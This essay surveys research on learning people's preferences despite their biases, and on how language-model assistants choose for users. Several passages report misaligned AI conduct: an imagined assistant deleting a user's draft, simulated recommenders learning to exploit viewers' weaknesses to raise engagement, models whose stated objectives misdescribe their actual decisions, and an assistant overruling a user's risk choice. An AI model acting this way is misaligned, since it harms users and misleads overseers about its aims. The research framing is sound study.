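A program can correct only for biases that its designers have included, and correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than correcting for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on this inference might delete her draft so that she could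 enjoy writing it again.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it. They still needed assumptions because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they supposed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two assumptions: that the designers know what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational.

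They tested this on twelve simulated people, most of them biased, who moved around small mazes with rewards in some squares. For each method, they inferred the rewards from a person's moves, planned the best route for those inferred rewards, and measured how much of the person's true reward the route collected.

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67% |
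| Assume noisy choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last method predicted behaviour better than the others. For a simulated person with no biases, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. So predicting what a user will do does not show that an assistant knows what she wants.

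Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. Their neural network planner was only approximate. When they inferred the unbiased person's rewards with an exact planner, they got 98% of the best possible reward, compared with about 87% when they learned the planner from tasks with known rewards. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, because someone may be impulsive about food and careful about money.

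### When irrationality is informative

An irrational person can reveal more about what she wants than a rational one, provided the assistant has the right model of her irrationality. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about her preferences. One who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges. With four possible sets of preferences, watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the uncertainty about which set she had, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver.

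Chan and colleagues tried eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated decision problems. Given enough data, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses made preferences easier to infer at some strength.

But when Chan and colleagues assumed that biased people's choices were merely noisy, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias often did better than the noisy-choice model, even if it got the bias's strength wrong. However, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two findings are compatible because Chan and colleagues measured average performance in particular simulations, whereas Skalse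 and Abate worked out how bad the errors can get.

None of these tests of inferred rewards used real people, and Chan and colleagues explain why testing on real people would be difficult. To check an inference about what someone wants, experimenters need to know what she really wants. If they learn that from her choices or from what she says, they have to make the same kind of assumption they are trying to test.

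### Biased raters

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the human comparisons that developers use to train language models, giving each comparison its own β. A language model judges how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the rater, and the more likely this is, the less weight the comparison gets. Horter and colleagues report that this produces a more rational model even when the training data are strongly biased.

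The outside assumption here is the language model's judgement of what a bias is. If a rater prefers an answer only because it sounds confident, lowering β to near zero makes the comparison count for almost nothing. β would have to be negative for the comparison to count as evidence that the other answer was better. So this method can discard biased judgements, but it needs some unbiased ones to learn from.

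A rater may also have no settled preference before she answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic on how people can form a preference while being asked about it. In that case, no model of the rater's errors can recover her earlier preference, because she didn't have one.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

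Online platforms infer what people want from their behaviour, often from how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

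In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at a series of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while she remains interested, and she could get W from spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. But the impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Her visit therefore has a part that she wants and an overrun that she doesn't:

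Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net value would be negative. Let W be 1 and v be 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
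| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only visit length can't distinguish a change that makes the user better off from one that halves the value of her visit, because her visit grows from four items to five in both cases. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, her visits lengthen until they are worth nothing to her, and then she abruptly quits.

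Moreish content can be good for the user, because what appeals to her impulsive self may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that, starting from the original content, v rises by the same amount as p. She is then best off with p at 0.5, where a visit lasts five items and is worth 3. Up to that point, longer visits are a good sign. But visits are longest with p at about 0.84, where she looks at more than nine items and gets no net value from them. The platform therefore can't tell from visit length alone when to stop raising p.

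Her decision to visit is more informative, because in this model only the reflective self makes it. However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and anyone who rejects the idea of an inner rational agent could object. An assistant whose developers judged it by how long people kept talking to it would need some similar assumption to distinguish a useful conversation from one the user couldn't bring herself to end.

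A system that knows which behaviour is impulsive won't necessarily use that knowledge to benefit the user. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated video recommenders for 150 users. Users were more likely to finish a video if it suited their preferences or exploited their weaknesses, but they benefited only from the match with their preferences. On a scale where doing something else was worth 0, a recommender that knew both and tried to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time but left users at about −2.4. One that always chose the video a user would most enjoy succeeded only 46% of the time but left users at about +3. When Gorman and Armstrong told a recommender nothing about users' weaknesses but still rewarded it for finished videos, it learned how to exploit those weaknesses from what users watched.

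## How well do language models act for people whose choices break the axioms?

Researchers can check whether an assistant makes the choices its user would make for herself, even though they can't directly observe what she wants. Ellis and Huang ran this test with gambles, including some that lead many people to break the independence axiom.

### Showing the assistant or telling it

The researchers recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed results from 267 of them. Participants first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs. They then each wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Later they made their own choices in 13 new pairs that resembled the first set.

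Ellis and Huang gave her prompt to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and her first 13 choices to another. They then counted how often each copy made the same choice as she did in the new pairs. They based her bonus on one gamble drawn at random from her own later choices or an agent's, so she had a reason to write a useful prompt. They didn't tell her that her later choices were the benchmark, in case she tried to make them match her prompt.

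| What the assistant had | All 13 new pairs | 2 easy pairs | 6 Allais-type pairs | 5 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier choices | 74% | 99% | 70% | 69% |
| Her prompt | 71% | 95% | 66% | 66% |

An assistant with no information about her matched 65% of her choices, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prompt added about six percentage points to that 65%, and the 13 choices added about nine. Two of those 13 were enough for the assistant to do as well as it did with the prompt, as long as they came from the hard or Allais-type pairs.

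The participants' own prompts did worse mainly because of what they put in them. When Claude wrote a prompt from each participant's choices, an assistant that saw only this prompt matched 73% of that participant's later choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and often mentioned expected value. The participants' prompts averaged 239 characters and more often mentioned the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

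### What the axioms cost

Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility model to each participant's first 13 choices. The model used a utility function for money, with one number for the participant's risk aversion, and allowed for random errors. It matched 75% of participants' later choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%.

This is surprising, because some of the questions were designed to catch expected utility out. The Allais-type pairs came in groups of three. One group in the first set used the same chances as the earlier choices between $3,000 and $4,000. With M as the medium prize and H as the higher one, the three choices were:

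- M for certain, or an 80% chance of H
- a 25% chance of M, or a 20% chance of H
- M for certain, or a 20% chance of H with a 75% chance of M

Under expected utility, someone who picks the first option in one of these three questions must pick it in all three, unless she finds the options equally good. If her answers differ, an expected-utility assistant gets at least one of the three wrong. If 13 questions include two such groups and her answers differ within both, the assistant can match her on at most 11, or 85%.

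But this limit matters only if another assistant can predict her violations, and none in this experiment predicted them well enough to gain from it. Ellis and Huang tried cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that permits the Allais pattern, and got similar results. This may be partly because the later questions used different probabilities, which Ellis and Huang expected to change the mix of violations somewhat. A model that learned her violations from the first set of questions could then predict the wrong ones in the second.

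Claude and the expected-utility model had similar scores but made different predictions 20% of the time. In those cases exactly one of them was right, and because their totals were nearly equal, each was right about half the time. So an assistant that obeys the axioms can match its user's choices as often on average as one that doesn't, though it will match her on some different decisions. With hundreds of one person's choices, an assistant might learn which violations she repeats, and restricting it to expected utility would then make it match her less often.

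### The people who are hardest to predict

A participant could show up to four Allais-type effects in the first set, counting reversals in either direction. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Each additional effect lowered the match rate by 2.6 percentage points for the assistant given the participant's choices and by 4.1 points for the one given her prompt. These estimates imply that both assistants matched people with no effects 77% to 78% of the time, and matched people with all four about 68% of the time with choices and 61% with a prompt.

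Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences are harder to put into words. Someone who maximises expected utility has to describe only how she values money. The cautious person in Buchak's theory would also have to describe how she weighs probabilities, though her choices already reflect both.

Some of these participants may have chosen carelessly. Someone flipping a coin would show two of the four effects on average, and no assistant could predict her next answer. The number of effects doesn't distinguish her from someone who reliably prefers certainty. But carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why the prompts declined more as a guide than the choices did, since a careless participant's choices should be a poor guide too.

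People were also bad at judging which assistant would serve them better. Ellis and Huang asked each participant to pick one of the two assistants to choose for her. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the assistant they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the errors came from their expectations. Those who relied on their prompts thought the prompts were a better guide than their choices, but on average their choices were the better guide.

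### When the prompt and the choices disagree

The copy of Claude with the prompt and the copy with the choices made different predictions 25% of the time. Their overall scores imply that the copy with the choices was right in slightly more than half of these cases. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the prompt and the choices, it still followed the prompt in 67% of them. They repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which followed the prompt in 49% of the cases where its own two copies disagreed.

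They link the difference to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, which they say give priority to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human comparisons of answers. That is a plausible guess, but the two models differ in many other ways. When a user's words conflict with her choices, which of the two the assistant follows depends partly on the model she uses.

Following the prompt isn't necessarily a mistake, even where it lowers the match rate, because the experiment measures whether the assistant matches what people went on to choose, not whether they were better off. Suppose a participant breaks independence twice and would correct both choices if someone pointed out the conflict, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. An assistant would score a match by predicting her second violation and a miss by making the corrected choice. Ellis and Huang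 acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ, for instance because of present bias, it may be unclear which are the person's true preferences.

### The same goal, different instructions

Users who want the same thing can get very different results from an assistant. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were dividing a gain of $4,000. Participants each wrote one prompt for buying and one for selling, could test them in as many simulated negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus that grew with their agents' share of the gain.

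In *Agentic Interactions*, outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated for people as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. Numerical representations of the prompts' text explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

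Some of the variation may reflect caution rather than skill. A failed negotiation paid nothing, so a participant who disliked risk had reason to tell her agent to settle early. The experiment also gave everyone a goal, whereas a user choosing between gambles has to work out her own goal. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can serve one user worse than another for reasons unrelated to the axioms.

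### What the model does when the prompt is silent

No prompt covers every decision, so the model's own tendencies determine the rest. Buchanan and Foster measured these tendencies in twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). They showed each model menus of investments that listed only each investment's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies), and required it to answer with a single letter.

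A language model produces that letter by scoring every possible next piece of text and picking one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a setting called temperature. This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality, with the score in place of expected utility and 1/τ in place of β. For models whose internal workings are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly, which nobody can do with a person. For other models, they estimated preferences from repeated answers.

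All twelve models were averse to risk, but the degree varied with the company that made them. One pair of investments offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. If a model values an investment at its expected return minus k times the square of its standard deviation, the safer one is worth 0.05 − 0.01k and the riskier one 0.12 − 0.04k. A model with k at 2 chooses the riskier investment, and a model with k at 3 chooses the safer one. A user who asks either model for "a good fund" may never learn that it has chosen an attitude to risk for her.

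The models almost always rejected investments that had both a lower return and more risk, and their rankings were transitive or very nearly so. But they were sensitive to presentation. Moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its score. So could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one already there. These shifts altered the model's choice only when two options were close, but those are the cases in which the user's own attitude to risk ought to decide. (The single-letter answers also left the models no room to reason, and an assistant that deliberates first may behave differently.)

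Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model further so that its choices matched chosen levels of risk aversion with high precision. This would help a user whose attitude to risk fits a single number, but the investor's doesn't, at least under the rule above. With returns in dollars, the rule favors the certain $2,400 in her first decision only if k is above about 0.00015, and the chance of $2,500 in her second only if k is below about 0.0001.

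An assistant might instead guess its user's attitude to risk from what it knows about her. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. One model labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men. Studies find that women are more cautious on average, but a gap this large is a stereotype, and an assistant that applied it would misjudge many individual women. In the harder task of choosing between gambles and sure sums as each person would, the models ignored the descriptions, and the difference between men and women almost disappeared.

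A default also affects many users at once. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a survey of research on AI shopping agents, cites early evidence that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products and that a model update can substantially change which ones.

### Whose preferences is the assistant following?

If an assistant has tendencies of its own, its user may want to know how much they influence what it does for her. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to measure this from choices alone. His model gives each option x a positive number u(x) for its value to the user and another, v(x), for its value to the assistant. With probability α the assistant chooses as the user would, and otherwise it follows its own values. The probability that it chooses x from a menu S is

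P(x) = α × u(x)/(sum of u over S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/(sum of v over S)

Suleymanov calls α the assistant's compliance, and the similarity of u and v its alignment. A perfectly compliant assistant and a perfectly aligned one make identical choices. However, the user loses nothing if the aligned one starts to follow its own values more often, while she may lose a great deal if the compliant one does and its values are very different from hers.

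To illustrate the test, suppose the user values Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam at 6, 3 and 1, the assistant values them at 1, 3 and 6, and α is one half.

| Who chooses | Cardiff or Bangkok | All three cities |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 67% Cardiff, 33% Bangkok | 60% Cardiff, 30% Bangkok, 10% Amsterdam |
| The assistant by its own values | 25% Cardiff, 75% Bangkok | 10% Cardiff, 30% Bangkok, 60% Amsterdam |
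| The assistant on the user's behalf | 46% Cardiff, 54% Bangkok | 35% Cardiff, 30% Bangkok, 35% Amsterdam |

Whether or not Amsterdam is available, the user chooses Cardiff twice as often as Bangkok, while the assistant, going by its own values, chooses Bangkok three times as often as Cardiff. But when the assistant chooses for the user, it picks Bangkok more often than Cardiff if those are the only options, and Cardiff more often than Bangkok if Amsterdam is added. This happens because most of the choices the assistant makes by its own values then go to Amsterdam, so the user's values have more influence on how often it picks Bangkok or Cardiff. Suleymanov proves that, within this model, such a shift appears in some menu if and only if u and v differ and α is strictly between 0 and 1.

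An analyst who can also observe the user's choices can then recover α. When the analyst subtracts the user's share from the assistant's choices, the remainder should have a steady ratio of Cardiff to Bangkok, and in this example it does only if α = 0.5. If the analyst sees only the assistant's choices, four options are generally enough to recover both sets of values, but not to tell which set is the user's. An assistant that follows the user 70% of the time produces the same data as one that follows her 30% of the time if the two sets of values are swapped.

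This test is less reliable when the user is inconsistent, because it assumes that her choices keep steady ratios. Suppose she follows the first row of the table when tired and the second when rested, each half the time. An assistant that copied her perfectly would produce the third row. An analyst who saw only the assistant's choices would wrongly conclude that it followed its own values half the time.

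### An assistant that misreads the options

An assistant can also fail its user by misunderstanding what she is choosing from. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. In their model, the assistant turns the real menu into its own version and recommends the option it ranks highest in that version, and the analyst sees only the recommendations.

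Kops and Tsakas assume that the assistant may misread menus, but that if one menu contains everything in another, the assistant's version of the first contains everything in its version of the second. They show which recommendations could come from such an assistant if it has a fixed ranking. Whenever enlarging a menu changes the recommendation from y to x, the assistant must rank x above y, and these inferred rankings must never form a cycle.

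An assistant can pass this test by recommending exactly what its user wants and still have the wrong ranking. Suppose she ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Her assistant ranks Amsterdam first, then Cardiff, then Bangkok, but it misreads every offer of Amsterdam as an offer of Bangkok. So whenever she has more than one option, it recommends the one she prefers, which is Cardiff if available and otherwise Bangkok. The error is visible only when Amsterdam is the only holiday on offer, because the assistant then recommends Bangkok. If a developer fixes the misreading, the assistant will start recommending Amsterdam, her last choice.

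The reverse can happen too. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, with cities substituted for letters, the assistant has the user's exact ranking but reads Cardiff as Bangkok, Bangkok as Amsterdam and Amsterdam as Cardiff. Offered Cardiff or Bangkok, it reads the choice as Bangkok or Amsterdam and recommends Bangkok. Offered Bangkok or Amsterdam, it recommends Cardiff, which isn't available. The user still gets the wrong holiday, even though the assistant never reads two different menus as the same one and an analyst can work out both its ranking and its misreading from its recommendations.

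Both of these assistants fail a stricter test, because each sometimes recommends a holiday that isn't on the real menu. The test requires every recommendation to be on the real menu and the recommendations together to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an assistant that ever chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Kops and Tsakas show that recommendations that meet both conditions could come from an assistant that reads every menu correctly and has one strict ranking. The analyst can then recover the ranking and compare it with the user's.

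But an assistant that copied the holidaymaker's cyclic preferences, and also recommended each city when that city was the only option, would fail even the first test, because its inferred rankings would be cyclic too. The test can detect an inconsistency, but it can't show whether the inconsistency began with the assistant or with the user.

### Stating the trade-off exactly

Both of these models assume that the assistant has stable values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real language models act as if they have such values, using simplified medical diagnoses. For each patient, they asked a model how likely a disease was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then found the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained the model's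 decisions.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for a deferral. If the disease has probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. A model that minimizes the expected penalty rules the disease out when p is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when p is above 50%, and defers in between. Anyone who knows the two switching points can work out the ratios between the penalties.

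A choice reflects both beliefs and preferences. Asking the model separately for its probability helps distinguish the two, provided that the model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues varied how they asked for the probability and added random errors to the answers, and their results barely changed.

They also asked each language model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of that model's decisions that each set of costs explains, averaged over two heart and diabetes datasets and two models of childhood illness.

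| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' descriptions of their own objectives were poor guides to what they did. The fitted costs had an advantage in this comparison, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions. The figures for fitted costs may also make the models look more purposeful than they are. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero easily explains this but reveals little about how they would trade a missed disease against a false alarm.

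Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's did so more often than any other model's. So even a user who can state her trade-off in exact numbers may get an assistant that only partly follows them. If her choices break independence, she has no such numbers to give, because minimizing fixed costs weighted by probability is the same as maximizing expected utility, which always satisfies independence.

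Giving a model better information can also change its objective. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of disease to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for a mistake. Predictions that updated the probability but kept the original penalties failed to show where the new information would help most. Their correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26, compared with 0.75 when the penalties could change too. A user who gives her assistant the true odds may therefore make it more likely to decide for her.

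## Does making a model more consistent make it serve its user better?

When a prompt leaves something open, the model's own tendencies determine the outcome for the user. Developers can make those tendencies more coherent unintentionally, because common training methods fit a single scale to contradictory human judgements. They can also do it deliberately, by penalising a model when its answers conflict.

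### Three replies in a circle

Suppose a user asks a model where to go on holiday, and it can recommend Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam. When raters compare these replies two at a time, they choose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff, each 70% of the time.

Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score s and assumes that

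P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

This is the noisy-choice model with β set to 1. The best-fitting scores are the ones that predict the right total number of wins for each reply. With 100 comparisons of each pair, Cardiff wins 70 times against Bangkok and 30 times against Amsterdam, which makes 100 wins out of 200. The other two replies have the same record, so all three get the same score. The fitted model therefore predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, even though the raters preferred one reply 70% of the time in each.

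If the three replies score equally, training doesn't push the model towards any of them. Developers normally also penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, so it keeps giving the replies in roughly the same proportions as before.

If developers collect more comparisons of some pairs than of others, the scores do differ. With 200 comparisons of Cardiff and Bangkok, 100 of each other pair, and the same percentages as before, Cardiff gets the highest score and Bangkok the lowest. The fitted model predicts that Cardiff beats Amsterdam 54% of the time, although raters chose Amsterdam 70% of the time. This ranking is transitive, but it comes from how often the developers asked about each pair, which is a bad reason to rank one city above another.

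### A mixture that nothing beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use scores. Developers train one model to predict which of two replies a rater would choose. They then look for a rule for how often to give each reply, called a policy, that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. A theorem von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. In the example, it gives each reply a third of the time. Always recommending Cardiff would lose 70% of comparisons with Amsterdam, but the even mixture wins half its comparisons with any other policy.

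A cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. Another 40% rank Amsterdam first, Cardiff second and Bangkok third, and the remaining 20% rank Bangkok first, Amsterdam second and Cardiff third.

| Reply | Wins against the other two | Policy with the highest Bradley–Terry score | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 80% against Bangkok, 40% against Amsterdam | Always | 20% of the time |
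| Bangkok | 20% against Cardiff, 60% against Amsterdam | Never | 20% of the time |
| Amsterdam | 60% against Cardiff, 40% against Bangkok | Never | 60% of the time |

Pooling consistent rankings can't produce every cycle. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. Here they are 80%, 60% and 60%, which add up to exactly 200%. In the first example they add up to 210%, so if the same people judged every pair, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

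Neither policy in the table serves individual users well. If users have the same rankings as the raters, 40% of them get their favourite when the assistant always recommends Cardiff, and 36% do under the Nash policy. An assistant that asked each user for her ranking could satisfy all of them, because their preferences only conflicted once the developers pooled them.

### Penalising incoherence directly

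Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to test and train models. Developers would generate artificial problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for any inconsistency, without anyone having to label the right answers. They could report the penalty as a test result or use it in training. Because the axioms are sufficient as well as necessary for rationality in the theorem's sense, a model that satisfies them all can't fail any further test of that rationality on the same answers.

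The simplest penalty measures how much money a bettor could extract from a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. At these prices, a bettor can sell the model one ticket for $0.30 that pays $0.50 if it rains, and another for $0.25 that pays $0.50 if it doesn't. He collects $0.55 and pays out $0.50 whether or not it rains. The total stake, counted as the sum of the two ticket payoffs, is $1, so his guaranteed profit is 0.05 per unit staked. No other split of the stake between the tickets guarantees more.

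That figure also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Lowering each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them add up to 1, and no smaller adjustment to both would do so. But the penalty is also zero for 0.6 and 0.4, or for 0.01 and 0.99, because it doesn't depend on how likely rain is.

For choices about spending, Andrews uses the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat introduced in 1973. The shopper bought X (four teas and a coffee) for $9 when Y (one tea and four coffees) cost $6, then did the reverse when the prices swapped. Her choices violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The index relaxes this axiom by ignoring comparisons that were close on price. A purchase of X counts as evidence that she prefers it to Y only if Y would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. Her contradiction disappears once e falls below 6/9, so her index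 is about 0.67 and her penalty about 0.33. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

A known defect of the index is that an inconsistent shopper can also score 1. Suppose tea and coffee both cost $1, so X and Y both cost $5, and she buys X. Later, tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and she buys Y for $9 although X would have cost $6. These purchases violate the axiom. But the first comparison was an exact tie, so setting e even slightly below 1 discards it and removes the contradiction. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem, provided that the model always spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have zero probability. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract and don't have this defect, but they are awkward to train on because they can jump when the model's choices change only slightly.

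A third penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget among payments that depend on which event occurs. The penalty is zero only if all the model's choices fit one set of probabilities and one utility function for money, in which an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth grows. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

These penalties could work against a user whose own choices break the axioms. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and penalising only conflicts within that role. If the role is to choose holidays as the holidaymaker would, an accurate model will reproduce her cycle, and the penalty will train it to misrepresent her.

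Developers can also make the model's answers consistent afterwards, without changing the model. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One compares every pair of options in both orders and gives each option a point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie. The other treats all the options in a cycle as equally good. Both guarantee a consistent ranking, which may include ties, and both would treat the holidaymaker as having no preference among her three cities.

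Their main example shows that an assistant can rank options consistently and still not match its user's preferences. When it rains, a user wants an umbrella or a raincoat and doesn't mind which. She would take a jacket if she had neither, and has no use for a laptop or keys. One assistant divides the objects into useful ones (the umbrella and raincoat) and useless ones (everything else). Its ranking is consistent, but if only the jacket and keys are available, it has no reason to offer her the jacket over the keys. Another assistant strictly ranks the raincoat above the umbrella, so it always reminds her of the raincoat, even though she doesn't mind which she takes.

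### How coherent are language models?

In 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas, including food and financial risk. Its average cost efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in similar experiments. The model is now several generations old, and Andrews points out that the experiment used relatively few budgets and only two goods per problem. More goods and budgets would give a model more chances to contradict itself.

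The more recent *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

Reasoning also pushed the models towards choosing whichever option paid more on average, unless they were told otherwise. In detailed tests, one small model, Qwen3-4B, switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeded the safe option's. An assistant like this would be more consistent than the user who chose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but it would overrule her and give up the guaranteed money.

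A test of the axioms can also miss a large change in behaviour. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Yet emotional prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A user who monitored only the compliance score might not notice that the assistant had stopped taking risks with her money.

It can be hard to tell what these questions measure. A larger version of Qwen3, offered a choice between $20 and $30, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

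Tests of transitivity give less clear results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on a total of 60,000 choices between gambles. It used two definitions of transitivity that allow a model to answer the same question differently at different times. Under the first, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. The second requires the model to behave as if it drew a consistent ranking at random for each choice, which sets the same 200% limit as pooling consistent raters.

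Violations were rare, but all of them occurred in the chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users. This doesn't establish that chat training makes models irrational, because a base model with no clear preferences could look more rational on these tests than a chat model with definite ones. Song and colleagues combined the results for the two orders in which each pair could appear, so a model that always picked the first gamble would score 50% on every pair and pass both tests. They also limited each answer to a single token, which left no room for reasoning.

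Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found contrary evidence. They fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices between lotteries and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. It predicted 94% of the choices of an instruct version of Llama 3.1, compared with 70% for the base version. For Qwen 2.5 the figures were 83% and 75%. So training a model to follow instructions seems to give it more definite preferences, which make the occasional cycle easier to detect. But the best function predicted only 60% of the choices of a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that reasoning improves coherence, unless the model had steady preferences that none of the fitted functions could describe.

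Models are less consistent in moral choices than in choices between gambles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. Of the 60 results, 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but only 8 did so when the model also had to favour the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in ten of its twelve sets.

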